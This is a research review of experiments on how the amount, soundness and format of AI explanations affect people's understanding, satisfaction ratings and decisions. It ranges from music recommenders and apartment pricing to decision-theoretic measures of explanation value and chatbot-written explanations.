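Their music recommender first picked artists that people with similar tastes listened to, then picked songs by combining 100 decision trees that used features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest explanations showed some of the real trees, less sound ones showed a single tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound showed only one feature. The more complete explanations listed more of the similar listeners and added the system's confidence in each song. The most complete also included a diagram of the whole process.

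Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommended songs each, and after every song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Soundness | Completeness | How people did |
|---|---|---|
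| High | High | Three of the top four scores |
| Low | High | Second-highest average |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly near the bottom |
| High | Low | Among the worst |

The only participants who correctly described how the system chose songs were in the group with the fullest explanations. The researchers had expected those explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Participants in the two groups with high completeness named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it didn't. The other participants named an average of 4.3 that it used and 6.3 that it didn't.

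Exact detail about one part of the system was less helpful without an explanation of the rest. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 for the others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the trees distracted people from the other explanations, because people who saw them looked at the diagram of the whole process about half as often. But one of the two groups that saw the real trees never received that diagram, which could account for the difference.

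These results are suggestive at best, since each group had only four or five people, and the researchers call the study qualitative. It does show how little people may learn from even a complete explanation. All 17 participants received a full list of the features the system could use, but each at some point thought it had information that it did not, such as the singer's tone of voice.

A much larger recent experiment tested soundness alone. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes based on one region of each chart. The explanation highlighted part of the chart, which overlapped the region the system used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 charts, learning the system's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers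 for 20 more.

Participants whose highlights had 70% or 55% overlap predicted less accurately than those with fully correct highlights, but the 55% group did no worse than the 70% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the system had used, which is a reason to test people's knowledge of the system as well as their predictions.

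### When visible detail hides a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that more information can make things worse. In its four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. In the first two, everyone who had the model's help saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see how much weight it gave each one. The two-fact model, for example, added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

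People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see the workings of the eight-fact model were worst, behind even those who saw no workings. The researchers had not planned to compare these last two groups, but the result was the same in both experiments.

The experiments also tested whether people noticed a serious mistake. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added the same amount for every bathroom. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not (p = .003 in the first experiment and p < .001 in the second). One would hope for the opposite, since they could see the $350,000 per bathroom that caused the error.

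In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned among people who received no warning, but not among those who saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's workings overloaded people, so they missed that the apartment was unusual. The warning's effect supports the idea that people weren't paying enough attention to the apartment's details.

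"Overload" may not be quite the right word, however, because the fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, and a price per bathroom and a price per square foot are not much to take in. Following the model's arithmetic may have distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, shortening an explanation won't necessarily help people notice errors, and a warning about the particular case might help more.

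### Recent experiments on length and detail

Newer studies rarely vary the amount of detail and then test what people understood. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did so by comparing two kinds of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual gives one value that would have changed the output, such as three enquiries. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as none to three, and so comes closer to stating the rule. Only the interval form significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. This fits the lender's case, where an extra number that reveals the rule is more useful than several that don't. But it does not prove that intervals are better than points, since one form can narrowly reach significance when the other narrowly misses it.

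Considering more features can also leave people with less knowledge they can use. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), more than 50 participants said they had started with a simple idea of how an algorithm worked and added features when they got a practice question wrong. Hardly any of those who ended up with a long list could say how the features combined. One thought the algorithm had something to do with views, retweets, the date and whether a post was about Trump or Biden, an idea that is hard to disprove but too vague to use for predictions.

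Other experiments asked people for their opinions of explanations instead of testing their understanding. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared explanations of a meeting schedule. About 64% found an explanation citing two people's preferences easier to understand than one citing three, and 81% found it easier than one citing four. The researchers wanted to study comprehension, but they asked only which version seemed easier and which one people would rather give to others. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small screens, people rated their understanding about a point higher with an explanation than without one. Full text and a shortened version did equally well.

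Effort is easier to measure than learning, but studies of how explanations affect it have mixed results. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three formats on 213 people. Those given explanations in the form of rules rated the task's mental demand at 59.4 out of 100, down from 64.1 without them, but overall workload did not differ between formats. The explanations came in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the drop. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which gave users increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care, warns that too much detail can add to the effort.

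Many people may not read the detail at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested explanations of an AI system's suggestions that used coloured highlighting, a longer text or a bar chart. To the researchers' surprise, participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly had not looked at them closely. In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment, the people who learned most sat with a researcher who asked them after every song why the system had chosen it. Someone who reads a long explanation alone, with no questions to answer, may learn far less.

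## Can users tell whether they have been told enough?

Asking people whether an explanation was clear and detailed enough is much quicker than writing and running a test of what they learned. According to Zhang and colleagues, common tools for this include published questionnaires and rating scales that researchers devise for their own studies.

People can tell whether an explanation satisfies them, but it is hard for them to notice what it leaves out. For example, an applicant who has never heard of the minimum income has no reason to think the lender's counterfactual letter is incomplete.

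### Questionnaires about explanations

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The statements are that the explanation:

- makes clear how the system works;
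- is satisfying;
- has enough detail;
- seems complete;
- tells the user how to use the system;
- is useful for the user's goals;
- shows how accurate the system is;
- lets the user judge when to trust it and when not to.

To check the statements, the researchers asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each one was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means people answered the items consistently. However, they seem to have calculated it from the experts' opinions of the statements, not from users' ratings of explanations.

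Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of technology such as cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and included errors and irrelevant details. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p < .08). The higher average exceeds 40, the maximum total for eight ratings of at most 5, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale. These results are weak evidence for Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid. At best, they suggest that people can tell a decent explanation from a deliberately poor one. Researchers still use the scale, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave all eight statements to its participants.

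*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapts the System Usability Scale, a popular questionnaire about ease of use, into a System Causability Scale. "Causability" is the paper's word for how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, including that the data contained all relevant known causes, that the user could change the level of detail, and that the user needed no help to understand the explanations. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1.

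The paper's only trial of the scale is one doctor's assessment of the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease. The doctor gave six ratings of 5, one of 4 and three of 3, for a score of 43 out of 50, or 0.86. Holzinger and colleagues warn that adding the ratings is questionable, because the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not be the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that their scale has been validated only in one small medical pilot. Expert reviewers of an Italian version, described in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), rejected the eighth item, which in the original concerns whether most people would quickly learn to understand the explanations.

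Every statement in both scales is favourable to the explanation, so people who tend to agree with any statement will raise the score. The System Usability Scale avoids this by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements. Separate items may also capture one general impression. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that explanations rated highly on one quality, such as completeness, were often rated highly on others, such as trust. Agreement that an explanation has "sufficient detail" also cannot show that it has too much. The study used a more helpful question, which let people rate an explanation from too simple to too complex, and satisfied people mostly chose the middle of that range.

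### Do people know what the inputs mean?

An applicant who reads "recent credit enquiries" in an explanation may not know what the term means, and might think the lender is counting phone calls to the bank. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents two questionnaires to help developers choose inputs that users understand. One has eight statements for numerical inputs, such as total debt, and the other has nine for categorical inputs, such as the type of loan.

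Rossberg and colleagues refined the wording with experts, focus groups and a pilot study, then recruited 1,440 people to rate three inputs each from medicine, lending and hiring. They used half the ratings to group statements that people answered in similar ways, and the other half to confirm the grouping. One group covers whether people think they know what an input represents and, for numbers, whether they can tell a high value from a low one. The other covers whether they consider the input important, fair and suitable for predicting the outcome. This second group is closer to approval than to understanding, since an applicant may understand what "place of birth" means and still object to a lender using it.

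The researchers define understanding as grasping something well enough to explain it to another person, but their questionnaires don't test whether people can explain anything. The applicant who thinks that enquiries are phone calls could still agree strongly with "I know what this feature measures". The statistical tests show that the statements belong together, but finding out whether the people who agree with them are right would take a quiz question about each input.

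### Early evidence that ratings mislead

Three experiments between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used, showed in different ways how far ratings can differ from what people know or do.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), was based on an idea from an older psychology experiment at a library copier. When a stranger with five pages to copy asked to go first, 60% of people agreed. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which is not a real reason, 93% agreed, about as many as when the stranger gave a real one.

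Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten people received no explanations, and ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten received real ones, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was. The first three rows of the table give median ratings out of 5.

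| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Found the scope and content of the explanations just right | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the recommended salad (out of 10 people) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

People who had learned nothing about the algorithm felt they understood it as well as people given real explanations did, and were as content with how much they had been told. Each group had only ten people, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were significant. The salad result may have another cause, because the empty text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

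Empty or unfaithful explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI system when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Eiband and colleagues recommend using an empty explanation as a baseline in experiments, which would separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of merely having one.

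*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand something, such as a bicycle, until they have to explain how it works. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests with an AI system's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7 at several points. Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 online.

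| When they rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants with a researcher present lowered their ratings significantly after putting their understanding into words. Online participants spent less time writing and did not lower theirs significantly until they saw their test results, ending up less confident than they had been before seeing any explanations. On average, participants with a researcher answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and online participants 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86.

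The test was harder than the self-rating implied. A rating of 4 meant that people thought they understood which facts mattered more than others, but six of the questions asked them to place a borrower's risk within a band of about 20 percentage points. Some participants could have been right that they understood which facts mattered more and still failed those questions. The drop in self-ratings after writing is therefore better evidence of an illusion than the drop after the results, but it was significant in only one of the two groups.

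Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared preferences with performance. People judged from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time advised them. It explained its advice either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. Each of the 65 people who received explanations saw both kinds.

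Most participants (63%) preferred the system that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Overall accuracy did not differ between the two systems, but listing ingredients made errors harder to catch. When the advice was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with similar meals.

The preference also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict the system's answer instead of giving their own. This time 62% preferred the similar meals, and accuracy was the same with both. Buçinca and colleagues think that people who had to study the explanations preferred the kind that took less effort, while those making their own decisions could skip the harder explanations and trust the advice. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

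### Longer answers and chatbots

Language models can easily produce a paragraph of explanation for any answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of that explanation affects people's confidence in the answer. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. For 179 of these people, the researchers varied both the certainty expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while responses that gave only the answer and the level of certainty had about nine.

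People were more confident when explanations were longer, but the extra hundred words did not help them recognise errors. The researchers calculated how often people were more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

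The models' explanations left out useful information about whether their answers were likely to be correct. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers separated correct from incorrect ones 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people reading the ordinary explanations. People were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in cases where the stated certainty matched the internal probability, for example where a model said it was not sure about an answer to which it gave a low probability. These models are now old, and most participants knew little about the subjects, so the effects may be smaller with current models or for experts.

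Newer studies use language models to explain other AI systems. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the kinds of chart that specialists use to explain a model, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that interpreted the chart. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people with the least experience of such charts. This is plausible, since the charts are hard to read. But the researchers did not test what people had understood, and they did not include a comparison text that explained nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the ratings rose because people understood more or because of the effect that Eiband and colleagues observed.

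Studies that do test people have mixed results. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people who discussed an explanation with a chatbot improved on objective questions as well as in their own ratings. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) reports that a conversational assistant gave people a better understanding of an AI system, and more trust in it, than a dashboard did. Users of both relied on the system too much, especially when a language model powered the assistant. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes as an open question whether conversation improves objective performance when well-designed alternatives exist. The participants in Hong and Roth's January study, described earlier, gained far more confidence than accuracy.

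Having a language model rate explanations does not solve the problem. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned no more from explanations that language models had rated highly than they did on their own. Brief explanations by experts did help the stronger learners.

### What ratings are good for

Low ratings are more informative than high ones. If most applicants say they cannot follow a letter, the lender knows that something is wrong with it, and finding out takes only a few minutes of each reader's time. A questionnaire would quickly reveal the problem with the circular letter in set notation, even though that letter is faithful to the model. A low rating may also reflect anger at the refusal, so the lender should compare ratings of different letters that convey the same decision.

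Ratings can also favor the better option when the difference is large. In Buçinca and colleagues' main experiment, people who received explanations rated their understanding at 3.84 out of 5 and answered correctly 74% of the time, compared with 3.67 and 68% for those who received advice alone. The ratings did not show which of two explanations was better when people could follow both. Designers face that choice more often than a choice between a readable explanation and one in set notation.

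Users can rate an explanation highly even if it gave them no information. Applicants might well rate the lender's false letter about job length above a true one that mentions both conditions and takes longer to read. Their ratings would be honest, but they have no way to check the letter against the model.

The impression may still matter. An applicant who feels that the lender is hiding something has a complaint that a quiz about the rule would miss and that only the applicant can report. Lenders also have reason to want to seem open. But a polite letter that explains nothing can create the same impression. Because the rating measures only how open the lender seemed, someone who knows the model has to judge whether the lender was actually open.

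Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance. Chromik and colleagues' experiment shows that the order matters too. A lender could first ask applicants to write down why it refused them and what would change the decision, and then ask whether the letter told them enough. Those who get stuck while writing will probably give a more realistic answer. An applicant who confidently writes that fewer enquiries would be enough will still be satisfied, and the lender will learn of the missing income condition only by reading what the applicant wrote.

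## Do explanations improve the decisions people make?

Many researchers study what people decide after reading an explanation, because people can be satisfied with one and still choose badly. Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. They use statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to work out how large that improvement could be.

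### What information is worth

The framework describes a decision in terms of:

- the state, a fact that matters but that the person does not know for certain, such as whether a patient has a disease;
- the actions available, such as doing a biopsy or leaving the patient alone;
- the utility, a number for how good each action is in each state;
- the signal, which is everything the person can observe before choosing, such as a scan, an AI system's prediction and an explanation of that prediction.

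The calculation also requires the probability of each state and how often each signal occurs with it.

In one version of the biopsy example, a biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy has a fixed utility between 0 and 1, say 0.5. If 40% of such patients have the disease, a biopsy has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. A doctor who knows nothing else about the patient should therefore not do one, since 0.5 is higher than 0.4.

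Now suppose a signal sorts the patients into two groups of equal size, one with a 70% risk of disease and the other with a 10% risk. The doctor should do a biopsy on everyone in the high-risk group, for an expected utility of 0.7, and leave the others alone, for 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the signal is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. In general, the value of information is

R(V) − R(∅)

where R(V) is the average utility of someone who makes the best possible choice after each signal V, and R(∅) is the utility of the best single choice without any signal.

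Information that changes no choices has no value in this sense. If the two groups had risks of 45% and 35%, the doctor would still treat no one, so the signal would have no value for this decision even though it would have some mutual information with the disease.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a system's input and output is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. This reasoner knows how often each state occurs with each signal, and always takes the best action. Adding the explanation cannot make the reasoner's decisions worse, because the reasoner can ignore it. It cannot make them better either, because the reasoner could have computed it. With X for the input, Ŷ for the system's prediction and Z for the explanation,

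R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one signal by processing another, without new information about the state, the processed signal is never worth more than the original for any decision.

The same reasoning applies to the prediction, since the system computes it from the input. A radiologist who could extract everything relevant from a scan would not need the AI system or its explanations. The result does not cover explanations that contain new information, such as details from a medical record the radiologist has not seen.

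Explanations computed in this way can therefore help people only because people are not ideal reasoners. Some cannot extract all the relevant information from the input, and may find a highlighted shadow on a scan easier to interpret than the whole scan. Others know the probabilities but choose inconsistently. An explanation might help people judge whether a prediction is right by letting them check whether the system used features they consider relevant. People who have no idea how the features or the predictions relate to the disease cannot do this check. They would need direct information about whether the patient has the disease, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

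### Three values of an explanation

To see how the framework's three measures of value differ, suppose a perfect reading of a scan would sort patients into the 70% and 10% groups. Doctors who see the scan and the AI system's prediction place 80% of each group correctly and biopsy the patients they think are high-risk. Their average utility is 0.54. When they also see an explanation, they place 90% of each group correctly, and their average utility rises to 0.57.

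| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | Best possible result with the input, minus the best possible without any signal | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Value beyond what people already know | Best possible result with the input, minus the best possible using only people's decisions without the explanation | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural value | People's actual result with the explanation, minus their result without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

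The explanation in this example achieves half of the improvement that was still possible.

The name "theoretical value" is slightly misleading, because the value depends only on the input, so it is the same whether the explanation is good or useless. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation alone. The difference between the two comes from information that the explanation does not contain but might help people find in the input.

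To calculate how much an explanation adds to what people already know, researchers collect decisions that people made without it and ask how well an ideal reasoner could do using only those decisions. This method counts knowledge that people have but misuse. For example, if doctors consistently did biopsies on the wrong patients, an ideal reasoner would reverse their choices.

Measuring behavioural value requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive the explanation or not. The value is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only how common the disease is. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a poorly designed task, since telling people how common the disease is would have helped them.

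The ceilings are hard to estimate for images and text because every image or text is different, so a reasoner who had memorised the data would always be right. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar inputs, limiting the number of groups so that predictions stay reliable on new cases. The ceiling then applies to a coarser version of the input than people normally see. The researchers advise showing participants the coarser version too, but the older experiments they reanalyse used the original texts.

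They also tried the method on chest X-rays, using the output of a rule applied to radiologists' reports to stand in for doctors' decisions. The images contained information worth about 0.12 beyond what those decisions already captured. Feature attributions and examples of similar cases supplied little of it on their own.

### Fake reviews and random highlights

The framework's first reanalysis uses an experiment from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). People recruited online, 80 in each group, each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was right 87% of the time.

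| What people saw besides the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues calculate a behavioural value of 0.10 for heatmaps and 0.08 for similar reviews, compared with the AI's answer alone. Another group saw heatmaps that highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random, and these had a value of 0.07. All three gains were statistically significant.

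Random highlights contain no information about how the system reached its answer or whether the answer is right. They most likely helped by making people follow the AI more often, which works well when the AI is right 87% of the time and people alone do little better than guessing. People followed the AI's answer 78.7% of the time with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Someone who follows the AI in a share f of cases, regardless of whether it is right, will be correct in a share

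0.87f + 0.13(1 − f)

of them. The second term covers the cases in which the person rejects a wrong answer. For real heatmaps, f is 0.787 and the formula gives 71.2%, very close to the actual 72.5%. People therefore did little better with the heatmaps than if they had followed the AI equally often without regard to whether it was right.

Lai and Tan take the difference between real and random heatmaps as evidence that people can find useful information in the highlights. That is possible, but highlights on meaningful words may also simply look more convincing. In every group, people followed correct answers more often than wrong ones, but this gap was statistically significant only with random heatmaps, not with real ones. That is hard to explain if the real highlights were helping people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

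Behavioural value correctly shows that decisions improved, but not whether the explanation informed people or merely persuaded them. This matters because persuasion would have made decisions worse if the AI had been less accurate than the people using it. Random highlights are therefore a useful control. Subtracting their effect leaves about 0.03 for the content of the heatmaps, and even that is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap (0.07 to 0.13 and 0.03 to 0.10).

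### When the AI is no better than its users

The second reanalysis uses data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020). They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply following it would not help much. Participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

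Guo and colleagues calculate behavioural values between −0.02 and 0.01. The lowest, a statistically significant loss, was for explanations that highlighted words in beer reviews supporting each possible answer. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so losses on wrong advice largely cancelled the gains on correct advice.

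Guo and colleagues believe their framework would have predicted these results. In the sentiment task, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. In the deception task, people knew little to begin with, so heatmaps and similar reviews could add more. But they made this comparison for only two experiments, after the results were known, and it cannot explain the gain from random highlights. Still, they sensibly suggest that researchers could first test people without explanations to see what they miss, and then choose explanations that supply it.

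Another option is to let people judge before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed these and other datasets to compare explained advice with combining independent judgements from people and the AI. Combining judgements was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no better than plain advice, while combining judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. It did worse in the deception task, where people's own judgements were barely better than chance.

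### Auditing a model with a simulated person

Guo and colleagues also applied their framework to a model audit. They trained one small language model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The auditor saw a prompt and one model's response, and had to say whether that model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations described one to five patterns in the model's internal activity. The researchers found these patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that also did well in the ConSim experiments.

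For an ideal reasoner, the value of these explanations rose until they included three patterns and then levelled off. With three patterns, they contained about 96% of the available information. The simulated auditor improved more slowly, gaining nothing from one or two patterns, 0.02 from three, 0.03 from four and 0.04 from five. The researchers conclude that users could learn to get more from the explanations, perhaps with training.

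However, no people took part in the audit. The language model Qwen3-14B acted as the auditor, and it had also written the descriptions of the patterns. The audit shows how to do the calculation, but its "behavioural" values describe a language model's behaviour.

Testing explanations on simulated users instead of people can be seriously misleading. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model used the same kind of hints to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. People were right 51.3% of the time and the language model 76.4%, so a test with simulated users would have made the hints seem far more helpful than they were. The paper suggests that the model could already recognise AI-written text.

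### The wider evidence

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between conditions. The paper reports them as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

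People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggest that the field give this question less attention. That may go too far, because they compared results from very different tasks and people, so explanations that help in some settings and harm in others could show no effect on average. They also had too few experiments to test whether the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI.

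The same researchers reached a different result for generative AI, such as chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI help improved people's performance more, compared with people working alone, when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they did not correct for testing many factors, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Explanations could also produce this larger gain simply by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. On average, people and AI together again did worse than whichever of them was better alone (g = −0.35).

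Reviews of medical research are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports improvements in 23 of 34 studies. But some of those studies compared explained AI with no AI at all, so the AI's predictions alone could account for the improvement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that explanations were associated with more accurate decisions among members of the public reading radiology reports.

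Three experiments from 2026 looked more closely at what explanations change:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.
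- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%.
- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model had written to be persuasive. Fewer people outperformed the AI with these than with its prediction alone, while neutral explanations made little difference.

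None of these experiments shows that explanations made people better at recognising the AI's mistakes, and recognising them is the main reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write explanations that lead people to the right answer, whereas most explanation methods aim to describe the model or please the reader. They collected 21,263 decisions by 2,452 people about whether a person or an AI had written a short post. Each post came with hints about what to look for but no verdict. The researchers used these decisions to train a program that predicts what people will choose, given a post and its hints. They then trained Qwen to write hints that the program predicted would make a correct choice more likely.

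In a randomised experiment with 1,277 new participants, people who saw only the post were right 50.2% of the time. The trained hints raised this to 63.8%, while five other kinds of hints gave between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of the five came from a model trained on 18,891 choices people had made between two explanations according to which they preferred, which is further evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In a second task, people judged whether a speech in the US Congress was by a Democrat or a Republican. They were right 61.7% of the time with the trained hints and 51.2% with hints from an untrained model.

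These are among the largest gains in this literature, but they may come from something close to label leakage, because the trained hints often conveyed the right answer without stating it. For a post that includes the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too", a hint could point to the neat balance of emotions, which suggests an AI, or to the informal language, which suggests a person. When an AI had written the post, 81.4% of the trained hints pointed to typical signs of AI writing, compared with under 40% of the other hints.

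This is not a fault if the only aim is a correct decision. But the experiment did not test whether the hints worked better than simply giving people the answer, because no group received a plain verdict. A language model playing a participant was right 76.4% of the time in the earlier stage, so people who accepted such a model's verdict might well have done better than 63.8%.

### Must users be able to check the advice?

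Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They offer this as the reason explanations so often fail. They count an explanation as successful if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, which is called complementary performance. They leave aside other uses of explanations, such as finding faults in a model.

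In their main example, an AI says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science likewise take a long time to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. However, the explanation can only confirm that a route exists. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, another route may still exist.

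A heatmap of the words that made a review seem positive to the model may accurately describe what the model used, but readers still have to judge the review for themselves. Fok and Weld therefore consider whether an explanation is faithful to the model largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. A quotation from a trusted source that answers a factual question is more useful, because the reader can check the model's answer against it.

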